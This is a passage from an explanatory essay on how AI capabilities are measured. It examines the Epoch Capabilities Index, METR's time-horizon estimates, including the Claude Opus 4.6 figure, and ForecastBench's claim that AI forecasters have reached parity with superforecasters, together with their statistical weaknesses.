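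In the index's equation, such specialisation counts as noise that is independent across benchmarks. But a model that is unusually good at coding will beat its expected score on most coding benchmarks, so its interval will tend to be too narrow, as with DROP's many questions about each passage.

A 2026 extension of the index gives each model four abilities, and each benchmark a weight for every ability:

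log odds of expected score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ − difficulty

The four abilities roughly correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. The extension also includes people, most of whom score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI and barely better than chance on GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern. One number isn't enough to compare people and models, because no single order of difficulty fits both.

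The four-ability version predicted left-out scores much better than the one-ability version, so the scores clearly reflect more than one ability. But only 6% of the table had scores, which was too few to identify the other abilities reliably, and repeated fits produced different sets of abilities. The fits agreed only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as average people at everything and that each new release in a family of models tends to improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten final runs placed some of the human groups differently.

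### Leaked answers and chosen benchmarks

A leaked test can distort the estimates for models that never saw the answers. Suppose that C, the linking model in the example, had seen some of test Y's answers in training and scored 50% on it instead of 27%. The estimates of Y's difficulty and B's capability would both fall from 1 to 0. B would appear to be one unit worse than A, although neither model had changed. If most models had seen the answers, Y would look easy, so a new model that hadn't seen them would look weak.

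Developers can also train models to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively, so the index may understate how far these models trail other models. Developers can be selective about which scores they publish, too. Epoch AI reduces this bias by running some benchmarks itself and using independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad results.

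People also design benchmarks with existing models in mind. Suppose a benchmark's makers write 1,000 questions and keep the 300 that the leading models fail. A new model that is equally good overall but has different weaknesses will solve some of the 300, and it will score well above the others on the index. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises this dependence on existing models as a possible explanation for the 2024 acceleration. Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons both showed faster progress, but a shared flaw could have produced that result.

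The essay also objects to the scale itself, which it compares to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as one from 85 to 100. Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so that in theory a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on it. But this depends on using the logistic curve. A different S-shaped curve could put the models in nearly the same order with different gaps between them. Claims about acceleration compare the sizes of gaps, so they depend on the curve more than rankings do.

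### Few models, many questions

The index uses average scores because many benchmarks don't publish results for individual questions. Ho and colleagues point out that, as a result, splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would make its questions count roughly twice as much in the fit, even though the questions hadn't changed. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing the individual results. Researchers could then use item factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that the same models tend to get right. It can show whether a benchmark measures one ability or also reflects question format or leaked answers.

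Fitting individual questions creates a new problem, because AI benchmarks have far more questions than school exams and far fewer test takers. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used the answers of 12 models to 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks to estimate four quantities for each question: its difficulty, its discrimination, a floor for guessing, and a ceiling for questions that even the best models sometimes miss. Each question had only 12 answers, or three for each quantity estimated.

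Their method, PSN-IRT, uses one neural network to estimate the models' abilities and another to estimate the four properties of each question, then combines them in the item response formula. It correctly predicted 80% of answers left out of training, compared with 72% for the best traditional method. When Zhou and colleagues split the left-out answers into two halves and ranked the models on each, PSN-IRT's two rankings matched exactly. Most of the traditional methods had a Kendall correlation of 0.97 between the halves, which means that one of the 66 pairs among the 12 models changed order.

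Zhou and colleagues then chose the 1,000 questions they estimated to be most informative. Among the strong models, the ranking on these questions correlated at 0.90 with a ranking based on human votes, compared with 0.24 for all 41,871 questions. These figures correspond to seven models, with the two rankings disagreeing on one of the 21 pairs instead of eight. That is a large improvement, but it might not hold for a different seven models.

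The study also treats an unusually high guessing floor as a warning sign that a question's answer has leaked, because even weak models get the question right. But only four of the 12 models were weak, so each floor depends on very few answers. A clue in the question's wording could also raise the floor.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how well such methods work on data like these. They took question properties and ability distributions from six benchmarks and used them to simulate answers under three versions of the item response formula. They applied four estimation methods, including a neural one of the same type as PSN-IRT, across 18,000 simulated conditions and compared the estimates with the true values.

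The classical methods were sometimes impractical on large benchmarks. The faster methods could handle the size, but their model rankings and estimates of question properties could be unreliable when there were few models or when abilities did not follow a bell curve. Zhou and colleagues' 12 models, eight strong and four weak, meet both conditions. Their method may still predict answers well, since a rough idea of which questions are hard is often enough, but its estimates for individual questions deserve less trust. Real data could also be harder to analyze than the simulated data, in which every answer followed an item response formula.

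Jiang and colleagues' warning applies less directly to the Epoch index, which has more models than benchmarks and estimates only two quantities for each benchmark's curve. For individual questions, the remedy is to include more models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* used 192 models on about 5,000 questions, 16 times as many answers per question as Zhou and colleagues had. Evaluators with fewer models can first test the method on a simulated dataset of the same size as their own, using abilities they chose. If the method can't recover those abilities, they shouldn't trust its estimates from the real data.

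## METR's time horizon: difficulty measured in human working time

The Epoch Capabilities Index has no natural unit, so a reader can see that one model is ahead of another but not what either can do. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, measures difficulty in hours instead. It pays skilled people to attempt each task and records how long they take. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes on half of its attempts. Its 80% time horizon is the shorter length that it completes on four out of five attempts. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), when the leading model's 50% horizon was about an hour.

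A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks are self-contained and come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR therefore compares a two-hour task with what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, not someone who already knows the project. Horizons also differ greatly between fields. They were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require using a computer by sight, according to a list of caveats METR published in January 2026 by Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the original paper.

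### From hours to probabilities

For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the times of everyone who succeeded. If one person took one hour and another took four, the task counts as two hours long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits this curve to its results:

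P = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (log h − log t)))

Here t is the task's human time and h is the AI model's 50% horizon. This is the item response formula with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. METR takes the difficulty from people's working times rather than from other AI models' scores, so it can fit the curve for one AI model without results from any other. Each AI model also has its own slope, whereas in item response theory the slope usually belongs to the item.

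Setting P to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/slope)

If a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, the second factor is 0.099 and the 80% horizon is about 71 minutes. With a slope of 1, the 80% horizon would be three hours. Because the curve has only two parameters, it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. Kwa points out that doing better on hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, because it makes the curve flatter.

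The tasks come in families of up to 20 similar tasks. METR gives each task a weight of 1/√(family size), so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a task in a family of its own, instead of 16 times. METR calculates the confidence interval with a bootstrap, which imitates new tests by resampling the existing one. Each repetition draws families at random, with repeats allowed, then tasks within each family and attempts within each task, and refits the curve. The interval is the middle 95% of the horizons from many repetitions.

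The intervals are wide. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because all the models attempt the same tasks. Even so, Kwa thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

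### Twelve hours or seven

In March 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, the longest of any model at the time, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Later models have overtaken it, but it is still a well-documented example of how much a horizon estimate depends on the analysis. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally, because the suite had few very long tasks and METR had guessed the human times for most of those instead of measuring them.

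That month, Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, tested how other reasonable choices would change the horizons. METR had just corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, a penalty on steep slopes that made every curve too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The table shows how some further changes affected the corrected figure for Opus 4.6. The value for a shared slope follows from Barry's other results.

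| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as solved | about 9 h |
| One slope shared by all AI models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correction for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the same correction | 5 h 20 min |

All these values lie inside the 95% interval, though the last one barely does. Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. The suite had about 230 tasks to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and none was longer than 30 hours.

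METR keeps most tasks private so that developers can't train on them, but about 15% are public. Leaving out the public tasks typically changed a model's 50% horizon by 5 to 10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's by 40%. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, success rates rose from 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% for Opus 4.5 to 100%, 100%, 86% and 100% for Opus 4.6.

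A leak could produce a jump like this, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. The model also did well on other optimisation tasks. Barry suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can change a horizon.

Shorter horizons had the same weakness. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay from December 2025, pointed out that the leading models' horizons had risen that year through the range from one to four hours, where METR had only 14 tasks. Most were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems, which developers were already training their models to solve. A developer could therefore lengthen a model's horizon, even unintentionally, without improving the model much at other work.

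### Why failing easy tasks can lengthen the horizon

If a model has a horizon of several hours, a steep logistic curve implies that it will almost never fail a one-minute task, but real models occasionally do. METR fits the curve by maximum likelihood, choosing the curve that makes the observed results most probable. Even a few failures on very short tasks would be extremely improbable under a steep curve, so the best fit is a flatter one.

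Suppose a model solves two thirds of four-hour tasks, so its odds of success are 2 to 1. With a slope of 1, the curve through that point gives a 50% success rate at 8 hours and 80% at 2 hours. With a slope of 0.6, the curve through the same point gives 50% at 12.7 hours and 80% at 1 hour 16 minutes. The flatter curve raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon, although the model's success rate on four-hour tasks is the same.

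Barry demonstrated the effect by altering Opus 4.6's results so that it solved every task that takes humans less than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. Tasks much longer than the 50% horizon would have helped to constrain the far end of the curve, but the suite had none. The same change made little difference to the 50% horizons of weaker models, because the suite had plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than those horizons.

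Other curves are less sensitive to failures on easy tasks. Barry tried one that always leaves at least a 0.5% chance of failure, several that approach 100% success more slowly, and some methods that assume no particular shape. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

To compare the curves, Barry left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted each model's results on it. The logistic curve with one slope for all AI models predicted best. Apparently, estimating a separate slope for each model added more noise than information. With a shared slope, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so models rank in the same order on both.

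Very high reliability is harder still to measure. Kwa estimates that a 99% horizon would require about 300 varied tasks at every length and almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, a perfect model would score 98%, and METR would have to report a 99% horizon of zero for every model. The requirement for almost no faulty tasks is demanding, given that the audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0 found defects in 31% of its tasks.

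### Errors in the human times

METR's bootstrap treats the human times as exact, but people vary a lot in how long they take. Barry found that 80% of individual attempts were within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of the experts' estimates were within a factor of 4.

These errors don't fully cancel out, because the tasks with the longest recorded times tend to be the ones whose times are overestimated, just as the best of ten runs tends to be a lucky one. If a task recorded as 16 hours really takes six, a model that solves it gets credit for a 16-hour task. This inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models, because their estimates depend most on the longest tasks.

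SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation) adds more noise to the data and measures the change to estimate the effect of the original noise, which can't be removed. Adding as much noise as the data already contained raised Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.6 on average. Removing the original noise should lower the horizon by the same factor, from 12 hours to about 7 hours 38 minutes. Individual simulations ranged from no change to an increase of 150%, so Barry could not rule out a true reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60%. As a simpler check, Barry capped all human times at 8 hours, which lowered recent models' horizons by only 10 to 15%.

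Another correction works in the opposite direction. METR ignores failed human attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. But when someone gives up after six hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%. Including the uncertainty in the human times also widened the confidence intervals by 14%. It is therefore unclear whether a full correction would make the published horizons longer or shorter.

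### A typical task and a random one

Two tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in how hard they are for AI, even if the human times are measured perfectly. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that, among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 solved about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. So if GPT-5 fails a two-hour task once, a user can't assume that a second attempt has an even chance of success.

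A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data in early 2026 estimated how large these differences are. It used item response theory (IRT), with a line for difficulty much like the one in the mixed models for GPQA Diamond:

difficulty = constant + b × log(human time) + task effect

The task effect is random and follows a bell curve. An increase of one standard deviation raised the difficulty as much as making the task 4.7 times as long. A ten-minute task that is one standard deviation harder than usual is therefore about as hard for AI as an ordinary 47-minute task, and one that is two standard deviations harder is about as hard as an ordinary task of nearly four hours.

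Because of this spread, the 80% horizon can mean two things. It can be the length at which a model has an 80% chance of solving a task of average difficulty for that length, or the length at which it would solve 80% of tasks picked at random. Suppose three tasks of the same length are easy, average and hard for AI, and a model's chances of solving them are 97%, 80% and 35%. Its chance on a random one of the three is only 71%, because the hard task lowers the average more than the easy one raises it. To reach 80% on random tasks, the model would need shorter ones. At 50%, the gains from easier tasks balance the losses from harder ones, so the two horizons are equal.

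For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reanalysis estimated an 80% horizon of about 21 minutes for a typical task and 0.8 minutes for a random one. METR's own figure was about 15 minutes. A company that delegates many tasks without knowing which are unusually hard for AI needs the random-task figure.

The reanalysis at first described METR's figure as a typical-task horizon. Kwa replied that it was closer to the random-task version. METR fits its curve to every attempt on every task, including the unusually hard ones, and never calculates an average difficulty for each length. Barry agreed. When difficulty varies a lot among tasks of the same length, the success rate falls more gradually as tasks get longer, so the fitted curve already includes the effect of the variation. The reanalysis's author accepted that "typical" was the wrong description, but doubted that a simple curve could give the random-task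 figure without explicitly averaging over the task effects.

If METR's figure is roughly a random-task horizon, the much lower 0.8 minutes needs another explanation. Barry suspected that it came from the tasks nobody had timed. The reanalysis treated errors in those tasks' estimated lengths as real differences in difficulty, which would exaggerate the spread in difficulty. Barry's own Bayesian analysis handled timed and untimed tasks separately and gave the leading models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. For the best models of late 2025, the two Bayesian analyses differed by more than a factor of ten. The untimed tasks matter most at the top of the scale, where METR had human timings for only about five of the 30 longest tasks.

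### Where longer tasks are not much harder

In METR's equation, doubling a task's human time always adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They replaced log t with a curve that could bend but never fall, and used the same curve for every system. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere the curve was close to METR's straight line. An increase in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart.

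Their statistical models predicted results on left-out families better than METR's equation with a shared slope did, on all 12 measures they tried. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest systems, the methods gave nearly the same curves, so this correction does little to settle how long those systems' horizons are.

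Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each system's estimated ability without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these estimates accounted for 99.6% of the variation in METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale. METR's chart therefore seems to record relative ability on these tasks accurately, even in the range where its times in minutes are misleading. But difficulty may not keep rising along the same straight line when tasks take days or weeks.

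### What the longer tasks changed

By May 2026, METR was warning that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new measurements of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

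The update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. This addresses the worst problem with the Opus 4.6 estimate, which was so close to the length of the old suite's longest tasks that a few tasks, or the shape of the curve, could change it by hours. The report also includes robustness checks and diagnostics of the time horizons. A month earlier, Nguyen and Fithian had urged readers to interpret horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially as benchmarks added longer tasks.

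METR also added more open-ended tasks, and models remained weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Longer tasks don't remove the errors in human times and may add to them, because paying several people to spend days on the same task is expensive. Adding longer tasks also changes what the horizon measures. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, even though the models hadn't changed. Horizons measured with the new suite are therefore not directly comparable with Opus 4.6's 12 hours on the old one.

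### The trend and the gaps

The long-run growth rate is much more certain than any one horizon. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error in only the latest horizon has a limited effect on the growth rate over a long period. The horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which is 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months. If Opus 4.6's horizon were really 7 hours 11 minutes, or 40% shorter, the doubling time would be 5.2 months, only 11% longer.

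In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, every treatment of the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, although a systematic error could change individual horizons by a factor of 2.3. Changing the tasks had a larger effect, with METR's January update shortening the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. Horizons have clearly grown exponentially, and faster than the original paper's rate of one doubling every six to seven months, but the exact recent rate depends on which tasks METR includes.

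An error that grows with task length would also distort the trend. METR has human timings for few of its longest tasks and estimates the rest, so if those estimates are systematically too high, recent progress will look too fast. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which would make the measured times too short and growth look too slow. Only METR has the data to check this.

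The exponential shape also depends on using human time as the unit. In the discussion of *How to game the METR plot*, a METR researcher showed that a different curve still produced exponential growth. The researcher attributed this to task lengths being spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale while models' raw scores rise at a steady rate. Another commenter noted that o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 had raw scores of about 66%, 70% and 75%, although Opus 4.5's horizon was roughly three times o3's. Anyone who thinks human time is a poor measure of difficulty for AI could describe the same results as steady improvement.

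Gaps between individual models are far less certain than the trend. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later with one of about 12 hours. At that pace, horizons would double every two months. With the private-task figure of 7 hours 11 minutes for Opus 4.6, they would double about every five months.

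## ForecastBench: comparing forecasters who answered different questions

METR can measure a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it, but that doesn't work for forecasting. A forecast is a single number, and it is hard to get right because the event is uncertain. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench gives AI systems 500 yes-or-no questions about the future every two weeks. Nobody knows the answers yet, so no model can have learned them in training. But each round has new questions, so systems released at different times answer different ones. The human experts used for comparison made forecasts only once, in July 2024, and the newer AI systems have answered none of their questions.

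Half of the questions in each round are market questions, taken from four public forecasting sites. On a prediction market such as Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 36 cents implies a probability of about 36%. Other sites, such as Metaculus, combine their users' forecasts into one probability, which ForecastBench also treats as a price. One market question was whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. The other half of the questions are dataset questions, which a program generates from templates and public data. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger give the example of whether the Philippines would have more riots in a particular 30-day period than in an average 30-day period of the previous year.

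The human experts are superforecasters. The name comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research project on geopolitical forecasting, which gave it to the top 2% of its participants, according to *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision*. The project ranked people at the end of each season, which lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023). A company called Good Judgment now owns the trademark and sells superforecasters' predictions.

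### The Brier score

ForecastBench marks each forecast with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25.

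The Brier score rewards forecasters for stating the probability they believe. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 60%. A forecaster who says 60% will score 0.24 on average, while one who says 100% will score a worse 0.40. If the two only had to name the more likely outcome, both would say yes and be right equally often.

Even the perfect forecast in this example scores 0.24, because nobody can know how the event will turn out. For an event with probability b, the best possible average is b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a test with 50 questions of each kind. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but has no special knowledge of the coin tosses, and averages 0.125. Another has no special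 knowledge of the rare events but lowers the coin-toss score from 0.25 to 0.15, and averages about 0.10. The second forecaster gets the better average mainly because the coin tosses left more room for improvement.

Forecasting scores can depend far more on the questions than on the forecaster. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) compares seven models and attributes 85.2% of the variance in their Brier scores to the question and 0.5% to the model. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) attributes 62% of the variance on ForecastBench questions to question difficulty.

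### Subtracting the difficulty

ForecastBench corrects each score for the question's estimated difficulty:

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

Suppose one forecaster scores 0.04 on a question with a difficulty of 0.05, and another scores 0.20 on a question with a difficulty of 0.25. The first has the lower, and so better, raw score, but beat the expected score by only 0.01, while the second beat it by 0.05. If the average difficulty is 0.15, their adjusted scores are 0.14 and 0.10, so the second forecaster ranks higher. Adding the average back changes every score by the same amount, so it returns the numbers to the Brier scale without affecting the order.

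For market questions, the difficulty is the market's own Brier score, based on the price on the day the forecasts are due. If the price is 90%, the difficulty is 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. This measure includes surprises that nobody could have foreseen. A surprise that worsens the forecaster's score also worsens the market's, so subtracting the difficulty removes much of its effect, just as comparing Holmström's two workers removes much of the effect of the conditions they share.

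Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench estimates their difficulty with two-way fixed effects:

Brier score = forecaster effect + question effect + error

The forecaster effect is how well someone does on any question, and the question effect is how badly everyone does on that question. Suppose a human scores 0.10 on an old question and a new model scores 0.06 on a new one, where lower is better. An older model answered both, scoring 0.14 on the old question and 0.08 on the new one, so the old question looks 0.06 harder. Subtracting 0.06 from the human's score gives 0.04, which is 0.02 better than the new model's score, even though the human's raw score was worse. The older model links the two questions, as shared models link benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index, but here the effects are added together instead of passing through an S-shaped curve.

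The link assumes that the older model forecasts equally well on both dates. But a model's knowledge goes out of date, so it may do worse on later questions and make them look harder than they are. That would make newer AI systems look better than they should in comparison with the 2024 human forecasters. ForecastBench limits the problem by leaving models out of the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff.

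Using the market to measure difficulty avoids this chain of models but similarly assumes that the market's accuracy stays constant. If prediction markets have become more accurate since 2024, beating them by a given margin is harder now than it was for the superforecasters.

The institute tested its adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that the ranking by difficulty-adjusted scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores. Two other ways of scoring forecasters against a reference reached 0.81 and 0.78. The adjustment is clearly better than no adjustment but, as with the Terminal-Bench rankings, a high correlation doesn't show that the top two are in the right order. A simulation also can't show whether real markets or linking models changed between 2024 and 2026.

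### The parity claim

In the original *ForecastBench* study, Karger and colleagues had humans and models answer the same 200 questions and found that expert forecasters beat the best model (p < 0.001). By October 2025, the best model was GPT-4.5, with an adjusted score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better), though GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had answered no questions in common. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend linearly and predicted that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

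The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* made the claim in July 2026, earlier than that central estimate. The leading system, from a company called Cassi AI, writes sub-questions, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them. The institute tested the hypothesis that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters and could not reject it. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

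A p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. Their accuracy could still differ, because a small test can easily miss a real difference, as with the drop in maths scores on GSM-Symbolic. To demonstrate parity, the institute would have to choose a margin in advance, such as 2 points on its scale, and show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within it.

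There is too little human data for that. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved, and they count for half of the overall score, as much as 521 dataset questions. Dominus calculated a 95% interval of 0.002 to 0.035 for the superforecasters' lead over the market. On ForecastBench's published 0 to 100 scale, this puts their market score between about 73 and 80, while Cassi led them by one point. The market half alone makes the superforecasters' overall score uncertain by nearly 2 points in either direction.

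The institute's post gave most of the necessary caveats: the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time, the results could shift as more questions resolve, and they fit parity better than a win for AI. "Likely reached parity" is a fair reading of the point estimates, because several systems from different developers had come close to the human score. The high p-values add little support, because a smaller test would have been even more likely to produce them.

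### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment sells the human forecasts that AI would replace, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. Its objections still have to be judged on their merits, and the institute had already disclosed some of the facts behind them.

The first problem is that ForecastBench compares AI models that keep improving with superforecasters' forecasts from two years ago. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch, who speaks for Good Judgment, quotes the institute confirming that the newer models and the superforecasters have no questions in common. He calls for a contest in which both have the same questions, starting time, information and scoring rules.

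Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the snapshot doesn't show superforecasters at their best. They worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas the company has them discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* says that about eight people forecast each question, while even the company's most basic commercial projects use at least 16. Choosing whether to test superforecasters individually or as a team is much like choosing whether to test a model alone or with its scaffold. ForecastBench may measure individual superforecasters' median fairly and still understate the accuracy of the forecasts a Good Judgment client would get.

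The comparison can also be unfair to the model. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 results objected that the institute had compared a single model with a crowd's median forecast, which is usually more accurate than any one member's. The objection applied to GPT-4.5, but less to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

Good Judgment also doubts that the questions require much judgment. It argues that dataset questions suit AI systems, which can quickly look up historical data and calculate base rates, and that developers now know what kinds of question to expect. The institute agrees that dataset questions suit AI systems and considers market questions a better test of human-like skill because they often concern new, one-off events. But one of its examples of a market question was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which Good Judgment regards as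 a dataset question from a different source.

The most serious objection is that AI systems may be copying the market. On the main leaderboard, the prompt for each market question includes a recent market price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted the exact price. Bastani and colleagues reported this themselves and pointed readers to a second leaderboard for models that get neither prices nor tools. The July post didn't discuss the problem again, although its headline result on market questions came from the main leaderboard, where models can copy the price.

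As further evidence, Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test that compared an AI system with the market on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI did no better or worse than the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says its superforecasters beat the market on these decisions, for example by giving a 100% chance to a rate cut in September 2025 when the market was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but forecasting 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier score on that question by only 0.0064. The central bank makes about eight such decisions a year, so the test has very few results.

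### What copying the price would score

Dominus worked out what a forecaster would score on the market questions by repeating the price in the prompt. ForecastBench publishes its results as a Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score))

Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced the index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* because squared probabilities are hard to interpret. A perfect forecaster gets 100, and one who always says 50% gets 50 on questions of average difficulty. They first wrote that the index rewards honest forecasts as the Brier score does. After a reader questioned this, the Forecasting Research Institute published a correction. On a single question, someone who believes an event has a 60% chance would expect a higher index by saying 100% than by saying 60%. This doesn't affect the order of the leaderboard, because ForecastBench averages the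 Brier scores before taking the square root.

The price in the prompt is ten days old by the time forecasts are due, so it is slightly less accurate than the price that sets the difficulty. In August 2026, the newer price had an average Brier score of 0.0769, and the older price's score was about 0.0076 higher. A forecaster who repeated the price in the prompt would therefore get an index of 100 × (1 − √0.0845), or 70.93, which Dominus calls the copier line. Superforecasters were 4.67 points above this line and Cassi was 5.67 above it, while 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries were at or below it.

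The line makes other scores easier to interpret. ForecastBench runs its own models on the same questions with and without the price. Without it, the median index was 51.5, barely better than always forecasting 50%. With it, the median rose to 68.1, but the models would have scored higher by submitting the price unchanged, so the increase need not reflect greater skill.

Dominus then tested each of 527 entries by resampling the questions it had answered. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false discoveries to 5% of all discoveries when many tests are run, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Only Cassi and the superforecasters, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017, beat the market by the usual standard for a single test. With 527 tests, the best result would need a p-value below about 0.0001 to count as significant on its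 own.

Dominus considers it fair to judge those two without the correction because other people had named them weeks earlier. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's reference group from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi, which the institute singled out for its high score on the same leaderboard, so the selection effect of picking the best of many entries still applies.

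The adjusted scores in the 527 tests compare each entry with the price on the due date, which is newer than the price in the prompt. This also makes the tests stricter than Dominus's summary suggests when it describes the 442 entries as worse than the price they were shown. An entry that exactly copied the price in the prompt would score about 0.0076 worse than the newer price and could fail the test if it had answered enough questions. Some of the 442 may therefore have matched or slightly improved on the price they were given. The copier line accounts for the difference between the two prices, and three quarters of the leaderboard entries still didn't beat it.

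A forecast close to the market price doesn't prove copying, since a good independent forecaster would often agree with the market. The humans saw the prices too, and one superforecaster justified a forecast by saying the market's 36% seemed about right. The copier line shows how much a forecaster improved on the market price, whatever its method.

### Why the human index fell

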